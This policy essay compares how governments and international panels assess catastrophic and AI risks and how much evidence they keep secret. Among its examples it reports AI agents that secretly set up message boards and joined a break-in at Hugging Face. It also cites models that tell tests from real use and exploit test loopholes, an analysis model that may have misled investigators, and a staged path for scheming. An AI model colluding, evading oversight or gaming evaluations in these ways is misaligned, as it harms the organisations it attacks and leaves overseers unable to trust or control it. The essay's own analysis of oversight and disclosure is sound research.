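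Congress required a much longer-term assessment of global catastrophic risk, which Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate the assessment with other departments and report to Congress within a year, then every ten years.

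Each report has to include expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also list possible threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast how the risk will change over the next ten years. For individual threats, the secretary has to give estimates only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible". Congress attached no such condition to the total, which is odd because nobody can work out a total without some estimate of the parts.

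The longer period captures more of the risk from rare events. A disaster with a constant chance of 0.1 per cent a year has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening within five years and a 3 per cent chance within 30. If the danger grows as a technology improves, the difference is larger, and a five-year assessment may miss most of the risk.

The secretary must regularly consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. Congress did not specify whether the experts should come from universities or have security clearances.

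### The classified annex that Congress dropped

Four senators from both parties introduced the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), in June. Both that version and the one that came out of committee in December required the report to be unclassified but allowed a classified annex. The codified sections on the assessment do not mention a classified annex.

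Both versions of the bill also gave intelligence agencies a larger part in the assessment. They put the director of national intelligence on the committee supporting it and required a review of how well intelligence collection and warning systems worked. They named academic institutions among the sources of experts. Ten days after the congressional committee reported the bill, a revised version became law as part of the annual defence act, but its sections on the assessment included none of these provisions. Neither the bill nor the final law gives a reason for the change.

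Although Congress dropped the clause on the annex, the secretary can still use secret information. The secretary can consult anyone else he or she considers appropriate, including intelligence agencies, and can classify material under the ordinary rules. Congress also dropped the requirement for an unclassified report, so if a future secretary sends Congress a secret assessment, these sections do not require the department to publish even a summary.

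### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. RAND published it at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) describes it as the department's first assessment under the law.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* summarised existing knowledge about artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, it described the causes and uncertainties and considered whether the risk would change in the next decade. It concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had increased in recent years and would probably continue to increase. The exceptions were supervolcanoes and impacts from space, for which it forecast no increase.

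RAND estimated likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". This condition mainly affects nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, which have no record comparable to the craters and old volcanic deposits that show roughly how often large asteroid impacts and eruptions happen. Congress is therefore least likely to get numbers for these three hazards, where they would be most useful because governments can do most to prevent them.

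RAND released the report without restrictions, so any scientist can read and criticise all of it. The public release does not show whether the researchers also saw classified evidence or whether the department holds a fuller version. Either way, a summary of open research would rely less on secret material than a British department does when it scores a possible attack.

The main weakness of the American system is its schedule. The next report is not due until December 2033. Research on asteroids will probably change little by then, but the chapter on AI began to go out of date within months. The secretary could order an earlier update, but Congress has not required one. The British government now revises its assessments of individual risks whenever it gets better evidence.

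### Nuclear war in the two systems

The British register shows quite precisely where public access to an assessment of nuclear war stops. In the 2023 edition, the government divided the subject into three scenarios:

| Scenario | What the public can read | Is the score public? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear war between two other countries | A description of the war and its effects on Britain | Yes |
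| Attack on Britain with conventional missiles and cyber weapons | A short description | No |
| Nuclear attack on Britain or its overseas interests | Only that the scenario exists | No |

In the Cabinet Office's scenario *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, one country wrongly believes that another is about to attack, and strikes first. The fighting causes catastrophic loss of life in the region. Fallout and climate changes then damage harvests and cause famine, food prices rise sharply in Britain, and large numbers of people may migrate there. The description omits the number of weapons used and the amount of smoke from the fires, so climate scientists cannot check whether the famine follows from the war. The National Academies gave the number and power of the weapons in their 2025 study.

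Even this scenario excludes a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which could do the most damage to the climate, because the United States is a British ally. For an attack on Britain itself, the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* says only that a separate nuclear scenario exists and is "held at a higher classification".

Only officials with the right clearance can read that scenario and its score and judge whether hospitals and food stores are adequate for it. There are good reasons to hide which targets officials consider most vulnerable, but they do not obviously apply to a broad estimate of casualties. Britain published such estimates during the Cold War.

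In the United States, anyone can read all of RAND's chapter on nuclear war. Readers with a security clearance can also consult war plans and intelligence, but these are separate documents, not a longer version of the assessment. Judging by the academies' classified study of nuclear risk, these readers would probably learn more about targets and government planning than about the chance of war. British readers with a clearance would gain an official estimate of that chance, but its accuracy would be just as hard to test.

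### The Dutch network of analysts

The Netherlands gives more of the work to outside institutions. Since 2011 its government has commissioned national risk assessments from the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, a standing group. The National Institute for Public Health and the Environment provides the secretariat. Other core members have included the research organisation TNO, the Clingendael Institute for international relations, the justice ministry's research centre, an institute of Erasmus University Rotterdam, and the Dutch domestic intelligence service. The network brings in universities, companies and other specialists when a subject requires them.

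The analysts write scenarios and judge how likely each is and how badly it would damage six national interests, including physical safety, the economy and the international legal order. They work through the scores with specialists in each field and publish the results, which the government uses to prepare its security strategy. Scenarios from different fields can appear on one diagram, much as they do in Britain.

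The Dutch system differs from the British one mainly in who decides the scores. In Britain, a department sets the score and outside experts comment on it, whereas the Dutch network writes the assessment itself and delivers it to a ministry. Dutch officials therefore have less opportunity to play down a danger for which they are responsible. Because the intelligence service is a member of the network, academics can also ask people with access to secret evidence whether a scenario is realistic, without seeing the evidence themselves.

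The network is not fully independent, since several of its members belong to the government and the state pays for the work. As in Britain, outside readers must also trust the intelligence service's judgement of hostile groups. But the same institutions reassess the same risks every few years, so their researchers have time to learn the method and notice when an earlier estimate was wrong. RAND's team, by contrast, had only one report to write, and the law does not require another for a decade.

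## The International AI Safety Report and its access to unpublished evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* has no formal arrangement like the one in the Dutch network, where academics can ask an intelligence officer whether a scenario is realistic. It reviews published research, but much of the best evidence on dangerous AI capabilities belongs to the companies that build the models or to government institutes that test them in confidence. Its assessment therefore depends largely on what those organisations have chosen to release.

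### Who writes the report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what harm it could cause. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to chair the work. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

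The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first edition that give the chair most of the power. He appoints the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and makes the final decision on the wording. Each country that attended the summit nominates one person to an expert panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

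A team of more than 30 writers from universities, think tanks and AI research groups drafted the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the country panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate, so companies could dispute a passage about their own products but could not veto it.

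The report is less independent of governments. Britain owns the copyright, and staff at its AI Security Institute form part of the secretariat. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host. The 2026 edition lists China among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

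### What counts as evidence

The report's rules allow scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence. Because the field moves quickly, sources need not be peer-reviewed, but they must be of high quality, and the writers must be open about which ones they used.

The rules contain no procedure for a company or government to submit confidential material. Their exception for government confidentiality and classification limits how much the public learns about how the report is produced, and it does not mention secret evidence. A company's reviewer who knows of an unpublished test could warn the writers that a sentence is wrong. The writers would then have to ignore the warning or change the text without a source that readers could check.

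Some company evidence reaches the report after the company discloses it. Bengio and colleagues write that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Their summary omits the test questions and the models' answers, so it is of little use to an attacker or to a biologist who wants to judge the quality of the tests. The 2024 rules do not cover information hazards, so the writers, and ultimately the chair, decide how to handle such details.

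When a test result is missing from the literature, a report based on published work also cannot show whether nobody ran the test or a company withheld the result.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are. They think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

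Access to confidential evidence would not fill all of these gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The developer would then have no confidential result to share.

The report also goes out of date quickly. Its team issued two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a single annual report, according to an International AI Safety Report press release (2025). No further update seems to have followed the February 2026 edition by late 2026, even though AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems that July.

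### The United Nations panel

The UN has a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by resolution. The secretary-general drew up a shortlist, and member states appointed the 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent governments or employers. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

On 1 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. It covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. It is much broader in scope than the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio's team narrowed to risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, as is the report of the UN panel on nuclear war.

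The panel can also respond to events. In September it gave the General Assembly a report on AI agents and the risk of losing control of them, which focused on the July break-in, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel warned that stopping the attack did not show that people could reliably control such agents.

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They pointed out that the preliminary report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. The preliminary report noted that no member endorsed every point, but did not explain how the panel had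 settled disagreements. Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments would filter later reports, citing the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

Their objection about evidence is more relevant to access to secret material. The panel had warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on results from developers and organisations close to them. Publishing members' interests would help readers judge the authors, but it would not give the panel new test results, and the United Nations did not announce any power to demand them.

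Since Bengio leads both projects, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### Confidential testing by the UK institute

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the part of the British government that tests advanced models. It has no power to regulate companies and relies on their cooperation for access. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns that if the institute mishandled a company's secrets, the company could stop providing them.

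The institute can share its results with another government before the public sees them. In 2024 it evaluated Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its findings with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two governments. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, thought the institute most likely marked information from developers as Official, the lowest British classification, with "sensitive" and "commercial" labels, though the institute had not told them this. British freedom-of-information law lets the government withhold material to protect national security, so a critic may not be able to force its release.

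The institute publishes its general tools more freely than it publishes companies' secrets. Anyone can use Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models. The institute has also published an incident report on agents that did things their testers had not authorised during cyber tests. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, cites that report as evidence that other companies' agents had also set up makeshift message boards.

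Late in 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news headlines, reported that OpenAI models had passed what was described as the hardest British cybersecurity test. It also reported the institute's warning that methods for monitoring AI models were advancing more slowly than the models. The headline about the test shows that capability has risen without giving anyone a method of attack. To judge how much it has risen, an outsider would need to know how closely the test resembled a real network, and how many attempts and how much help the model had. A testing institute can usually publish those facts while keeping the commands and software flaws secret.

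### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI had been testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Agents it meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine what had happened. This gave METR an unusual chance to inspect a company's private records.

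METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August and describes the conditions of access along with the findings. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits to run its analysis.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but worked there for six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss agents whose activity looked different. After METR noted in a private draft that its data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simpler search for agents that used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. It concluded that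 its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

This improvement came from criticism that METR made before publication. Outside readers have to take the result on trust because they cannot see the transcripts.

| Evidence | What METR could examine | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Totals, charts and selected messages |
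| The agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | 30 or fewer verbatim extracts, with others paraphrased |
| The internal model behind most of the attack | Records of its behaviour, but no chance to question the model | A short description, with some details of its training and use removed |
| OpenAI's staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | METR's account of what it learned |

OpenAI set the period METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out how training had produced the agents' behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. They also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had separately argued that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should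 look for root causes and test whether the developer's countermeasures would address them.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that the model made mistakes and sometimes judged the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. METR probably had to rely on the model to finish in six days, but this makes the details of the account less certain than the broad outline, which METR could check against the messages.

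OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public before METR published its report, except a description of the general scope and terms of METR's work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also cut some figures and technical details. METR gives intellectual property as the reason for most of the marked cuts, so commercial secrecy seems to have shaped the text more than fear of helping an attacker.

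METR did win one useful protection, a statement on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that somebody who saw the missing material considered whether it mattered.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. The investigators stood by their findings but admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the same access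 and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and wanted this required by law if necessary.

Under such a law, a company could not choose the dates or the questions. But OpenAI opened its records within weeks and supplied more data when METR asked, whereas a company facing a compulsory inquiry might have let its lawyers answer instead. METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did in that week of July, but it cannot show whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack, because that was outside the agreed scope.

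### Two proposals for sharing test results

The parties negotiated METR's terms for one incident. Two papers propose general rules for deciding who should learn about a dangerous capability and when.

In 2024 the leading AI developers promised to share with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, details that they could not make public. Pistillo and Stix, both at the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the promise was too vague. They proposed a scheme that starts from "precursory capabilities", simpler skills without which a model could not do the dangerous thing. For instance, a burglar who wants to empty a vault must first be able to hold the tools and then learn to pick locks. Stix later joined the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.

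They arrange these skills in zones leading to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. In an early zone, the system can reason about the fact that people can affect it. Later it can lie about its abilities, and near the red line it can lie about its goals even under close supervision.

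Pistillo and Stix recommend four steps:

1. A developer reports each precursory capability when its own tests first find it, before releasing the model.
2. The report goes to a government AI safety institute.
3. The institute protects the information more strictly as the skill gets closer to the red line, and classifies it if necessary.
4. The institute alerts its counterparts abroad, provided they can keep the information secure.

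For the last step, Pistillo and Stix suggest a "tearline", which intelligence agencies use to share the substance of a secret report without its sources or methods. The main difficulty is agreeing on the zones. They offer their own list only as an illustration, and a model might become dangerous through a combination of skills that nobody had put on the path.

Thurnherr considered the narrower problem of what the British and American institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. If sharing a piece of information would be useful, an official then asks whether it includes sensitive company secrets, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked. If both answers are clearly no, the information is a "No Brainer", which the institutes should share by default. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which they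 should keep from the network for now, though they might share it with a close ally. Anything else falls into a "Gray Area", which officials decide case by case.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the British institute tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network. The model takes over the network in 12 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 of 40 for its predecessor. An official could divide the record like this:

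| Part of the record | Company secret? | Harmful if leaked? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition of a successful takeover | No | No | Share |
| The score, before the model's release | Yes | Unclear | Keep from the network |
| The score, after release | Unclear | Unclear | Decide case by case |
| The method testers used to get the best performance from the model | No | Unclear | Decide case by case |
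| Full transcripts of the successful attacks | Yes | Yes | Keep from the network |

If the company then agreed to publication of the score, outsiders could check whether chance might explain the rise. If they treated the attempts as independent, a standard calculation would give a 95 per cent range of about 18 to 45 per cent for the new model's true success rate and 1 to 17 per cent for the old one's, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. They could not tell from the score whether the simulated network had realistic defences, so the institute would also have to describe the network's design. Outsiders would not need the transcripts for either check.

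Under Pistillo and Stix's approach, the company would already have reported the earlier model's two successes as a warning sign. When the new score came in, the institute could tell its foreign counterparts, in a tearline that left out the company's name and the method, that an unreleased model had entered a more dangerous zone. Other governments would then have time to strengthen their defences, whereas under Thurnherr's rules most of them might hear nothing until the model was on sale.

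Thurnherr's caution makes sense while companies provide access voluntarily, because an institute that leaks one result may not receive the next. She recognises that this argument would be weaker if governments could compel companies to share information. Both proposals mainly move evidence between companies and governments, and Pistillo and Stix explicitly leave public disclosure aside. The *International AI Safety Report* still could not cite the score until somebody published it.

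## Classified testing of AI models in the United States

The American government also holds test scores that an international report cannot cite. Its main tester until the summer of 2026 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government later renamed the centre CAISSI. By May 2026 it had agreements with five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

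The centre could also test models in classified settings, where staff with clearances can write questions based on secret knowledge and judge whether the answers are right. An uncleared tester who asks a model about a weapon may get a fluent reply but be unable to tell whether it is correct.

The centre had no duty to tell the public its findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Even so, the centre published some evaluations. In 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per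 cent for American models. Readers could ask which trick the testers had used and whether the comparison was fair.

In June 2026 the press reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. On 26 June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about these reports. By the time the public evaluations ended, a new presidential order had put agencies outside the Commerce Department in charge of testing models' cyber capabilities.

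### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Its third section deals with the most capable models.

Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (a set of tests and a way of scoring them) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency led the work, and NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

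The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting several other officials, none of them from the Commerce Department. On a strict reading, this determination covers only where the threshold lies, but commentators generally take it to cover the decision on each model as well.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never reach the threshold. Section 3 also does not mention the danger of people losing control of an AI system. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety towards security against attacks. Classified testing under the order is therefore, at most, one part of a catastrophic risk assessment.

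Section 3(b) told the same agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

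The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

Section 3(c) of the order bars reading section 3 as authorising a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This protects developers less than it appears to, because it does not limit the government's powers outside section 3. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

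Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, sending Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Within 90 minutes the company had suspended access to two of its models worldwide, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued over the framework. The department first let unnamed trusted partners use one of the models again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. After seeing this, a developer might well hesitate to decline a voluntary review. Taking part could become close to compulsory in practice, according to the Mondaq commentary.

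### A framework that stayed unpublished

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An unnamed White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

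Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would store models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who used them, and involve officials from several parts of the administration in the review. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, that the framework applies to models whose developers do not release the code.

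The companies that discussed the framework at the White House agreed to it. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry, like the public, still did not know the thresholds, which models were included, or who the trusted partners were.

The White House's stated reason was that parts of the evaluation had to remain secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. That is a reason to withhold test questions, but it does not explain why the rules for submitting a model should also be secret.

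In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and had found the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose whether a review took place. It is not clear from Altman's remark whether Astra passed the threshold, or whether the testers found a problem that OpenAI then fixed.

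### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It asked for the text, the names of the participants, the terms on which companies took part, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

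The group also asked the court to make the agencies act faster. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that each time a new model is reviewed under secret rules, the public loses the chance to examine the decision in time to influence it. It also says that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. In September the two sides reached an agreement, and the group narrowed its request to four categories of records.

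The agreement did not lead to the release of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director dated 30 October 2026. Protect Democracy has posted the letter with an index of the records. The government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full.

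| Records | Pages | Description in the index | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, in this case a 2015 law on sharing details of cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, including legal advice and the president's communications.

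The first row is the hardest to reconcile with what the White House had said. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified records, but in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Either the official was wrong or someone classified at least part of it later. US rules allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but a senior official must take responsibility for each such decision. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", wording that falls between the definitions of Secret and Top Secret.

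The second row does not make the legal basis any clearer. The government's only record on the subject is a draft order, written nine days before the president signed Order 14409, that includes discussion with government lawyers. Agencies can usually keep such advice private. But if no finished document explains the programme's legal authority, Congress has nothing to examine either.

According to the index of the unread emails, the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that AI companies gave to the government, so officials seem to have been approving names from the companies' own customers. This is a working form of need-to-know release, which nobody managed to set up for the bird flu papers. It was easier to arrange for AI models because each company already controlled access to its model and knew its customers. A hospital or university laboratory that is not a customer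 may have no way onto the list.

Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to describe how much they could not release of any document that mixed exempt and releasable material. The government replied that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. This is a strong claim about a seven-page document on a voluntary procedure, and a judge can test it by reading the document in private. The exemptions are only the government's own grounds for refusing.

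### How much of the testing needs to be secret

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects the benchmark. If a hostile state knew which software attacks the tests covered, it could work out which ones the government was unable to detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this risk in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, which otherwise criticises the order. A developer that had the test questions could also train a model to fall just short of the threshold. Even the news that a model had crossed the threshold might help a thief decide which company to attack.

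A columnist at Semafor thought the reviews were mainly useful for giving the government a head start in attacking other countries' systems and protecting its own, and that the government would want to keep this private anyway. He also doubted that there was much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If he is right about that, outside criticism would be especially valuable, since the testers are probably making mistakes that specialists elsewhere could spot.

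Hickok argues for disclosure mostly on grounds of consistency. Smaller companies and academic researchers cannot find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it equally. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. A reviewer who favoured one company or used an outdated test would be hard to catch.

Protect Democracy compared the government with the AI industry. Within about six weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, both OpenAI and METR had published long accounts of what went wrong. Other testers could use these accounts to look for the same behaviour, but they could not find out whether the government's review tested for it. The comparison makes OpenAI look slightly more open than it was, since the company had cut METR's text and limited its questions. Still, a developer could publish a good deal about a serious cyber incident while repairs were under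 way.

Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, the transcripts and the flaws that a model finds in real software. They apply much less to the number of reviews, the procedure for appeals or the rules for choosing partners. Britain's institute, which also depends on companies' goodwill, publishes some of its tools and findings. The Congressional Research Service raised the risk that an agency that collects sensitive details of every leading model becomes an attractive target itself, which publication would not solve.

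### Outside assessors with clearances

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed a way to check the benchmark without making it public. Her main objection to the order is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts cannot catch errors.

Liu recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are organisations that the government pays to do long-term research, usually under contracts that restrict other work. RAND runs several, and Liu names four candidates run by other organisations, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff. An assessor would act as an intermediary between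 the developer and the government, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money.

She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company, for instance, could then check whether it qualified and object if officials rejected it. This part of the plan needs no secret evidence, and the government could adopt it even without the rest.

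The assessors would be independent of the AI companies because they do not depend on fees from the developers whose models they test. They would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays several of them. Outsiders could learn who had checked the work but not what they had objected to, as with the reviewers of the academies' classified nuclear study. An assessor could reduce this problem by publishing a short annual statement on whether it agreed with the threshold and how many of its recommendations the NSA had accepted.

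### A nuclear classifier with a published score

Anthropic had already worked on secret material with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, and published a measure of the result. A company cannot easily test on its own whether its model reveals nuclear secrets. Its staff are not supposed to know those secrets, and under the born-secret rule a correct answer could be classified from the moment the model produced it.

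The NNSA's experts tested Anthropic's model, Claude, in a secure setting. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list's level of secrecy allowed Anthropic's engineers to see it, and the engineers used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or worrying.

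In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier, tested on a few hundred invented prompts, had caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 per cent. The report left out the list of warning signs, which would have helped anyone trying to avoid detection.

The score is less impressive than it looks, and because it is public, anyone can work out why. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, a test with no false alarms would be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1 per cent. If the actual rate were only 0.1 per cent, and one conversation in 100,000 were a genuine attempt to learn about weapons, ten million conversations would include 100 genuine attempts. The classifier would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other conversations, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right.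 When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations, at a time when events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons.

Outsiders still cannot judge whether the warning signs are the right ones. If the NNSA's list missed a route to a weapon, the invented prompts would probably miss it too, and the classifier could score well while failing to detect it.

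### Covert tests by the government's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looks for exploitable weaknesses by having investigators pose as members of the public or as businesses and try to get past safeguards. In 2022, GAO reported that its investigators had bought radioactive material they should not have been able to obtain. It told the public that the safeguard had failed and which agency should fix it. GAO published another report on covert tests in November 2026.

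Auditors can do this because revealing that a safeguard failed is usually much less dangerous than revealing how it was defeated. The government could report on an AI model in the same way, by naming the kind of safeguard that failed and later confirming that the developer had repaired it. GAO also works for Congress, not the agency it tests, so it has less reason to hide an embarrassing result. Order 14409 gives GAO no role, as Hickok noted.

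### Could the government classify AI research itself?

Some people want secrecy to begin before a model is ready to test. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading laboratories' key methods needed to be protected like other defence secrets, and predicted that the most important work would move to a secure government-controlled site. Others look to the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a law that would make certain AI research secret as soon as it is produced.

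The president could not use an ordinary classification order to make private AI testing secret. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, pays for or otherwise controls, and they may not classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security. The government can also require secrecy by contract, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former intelligence officer who had published a book without review. Neither power covers a company or professor who has taken no government money and signed no agreement, so Congress would have to pass a new law to make their testing secret.

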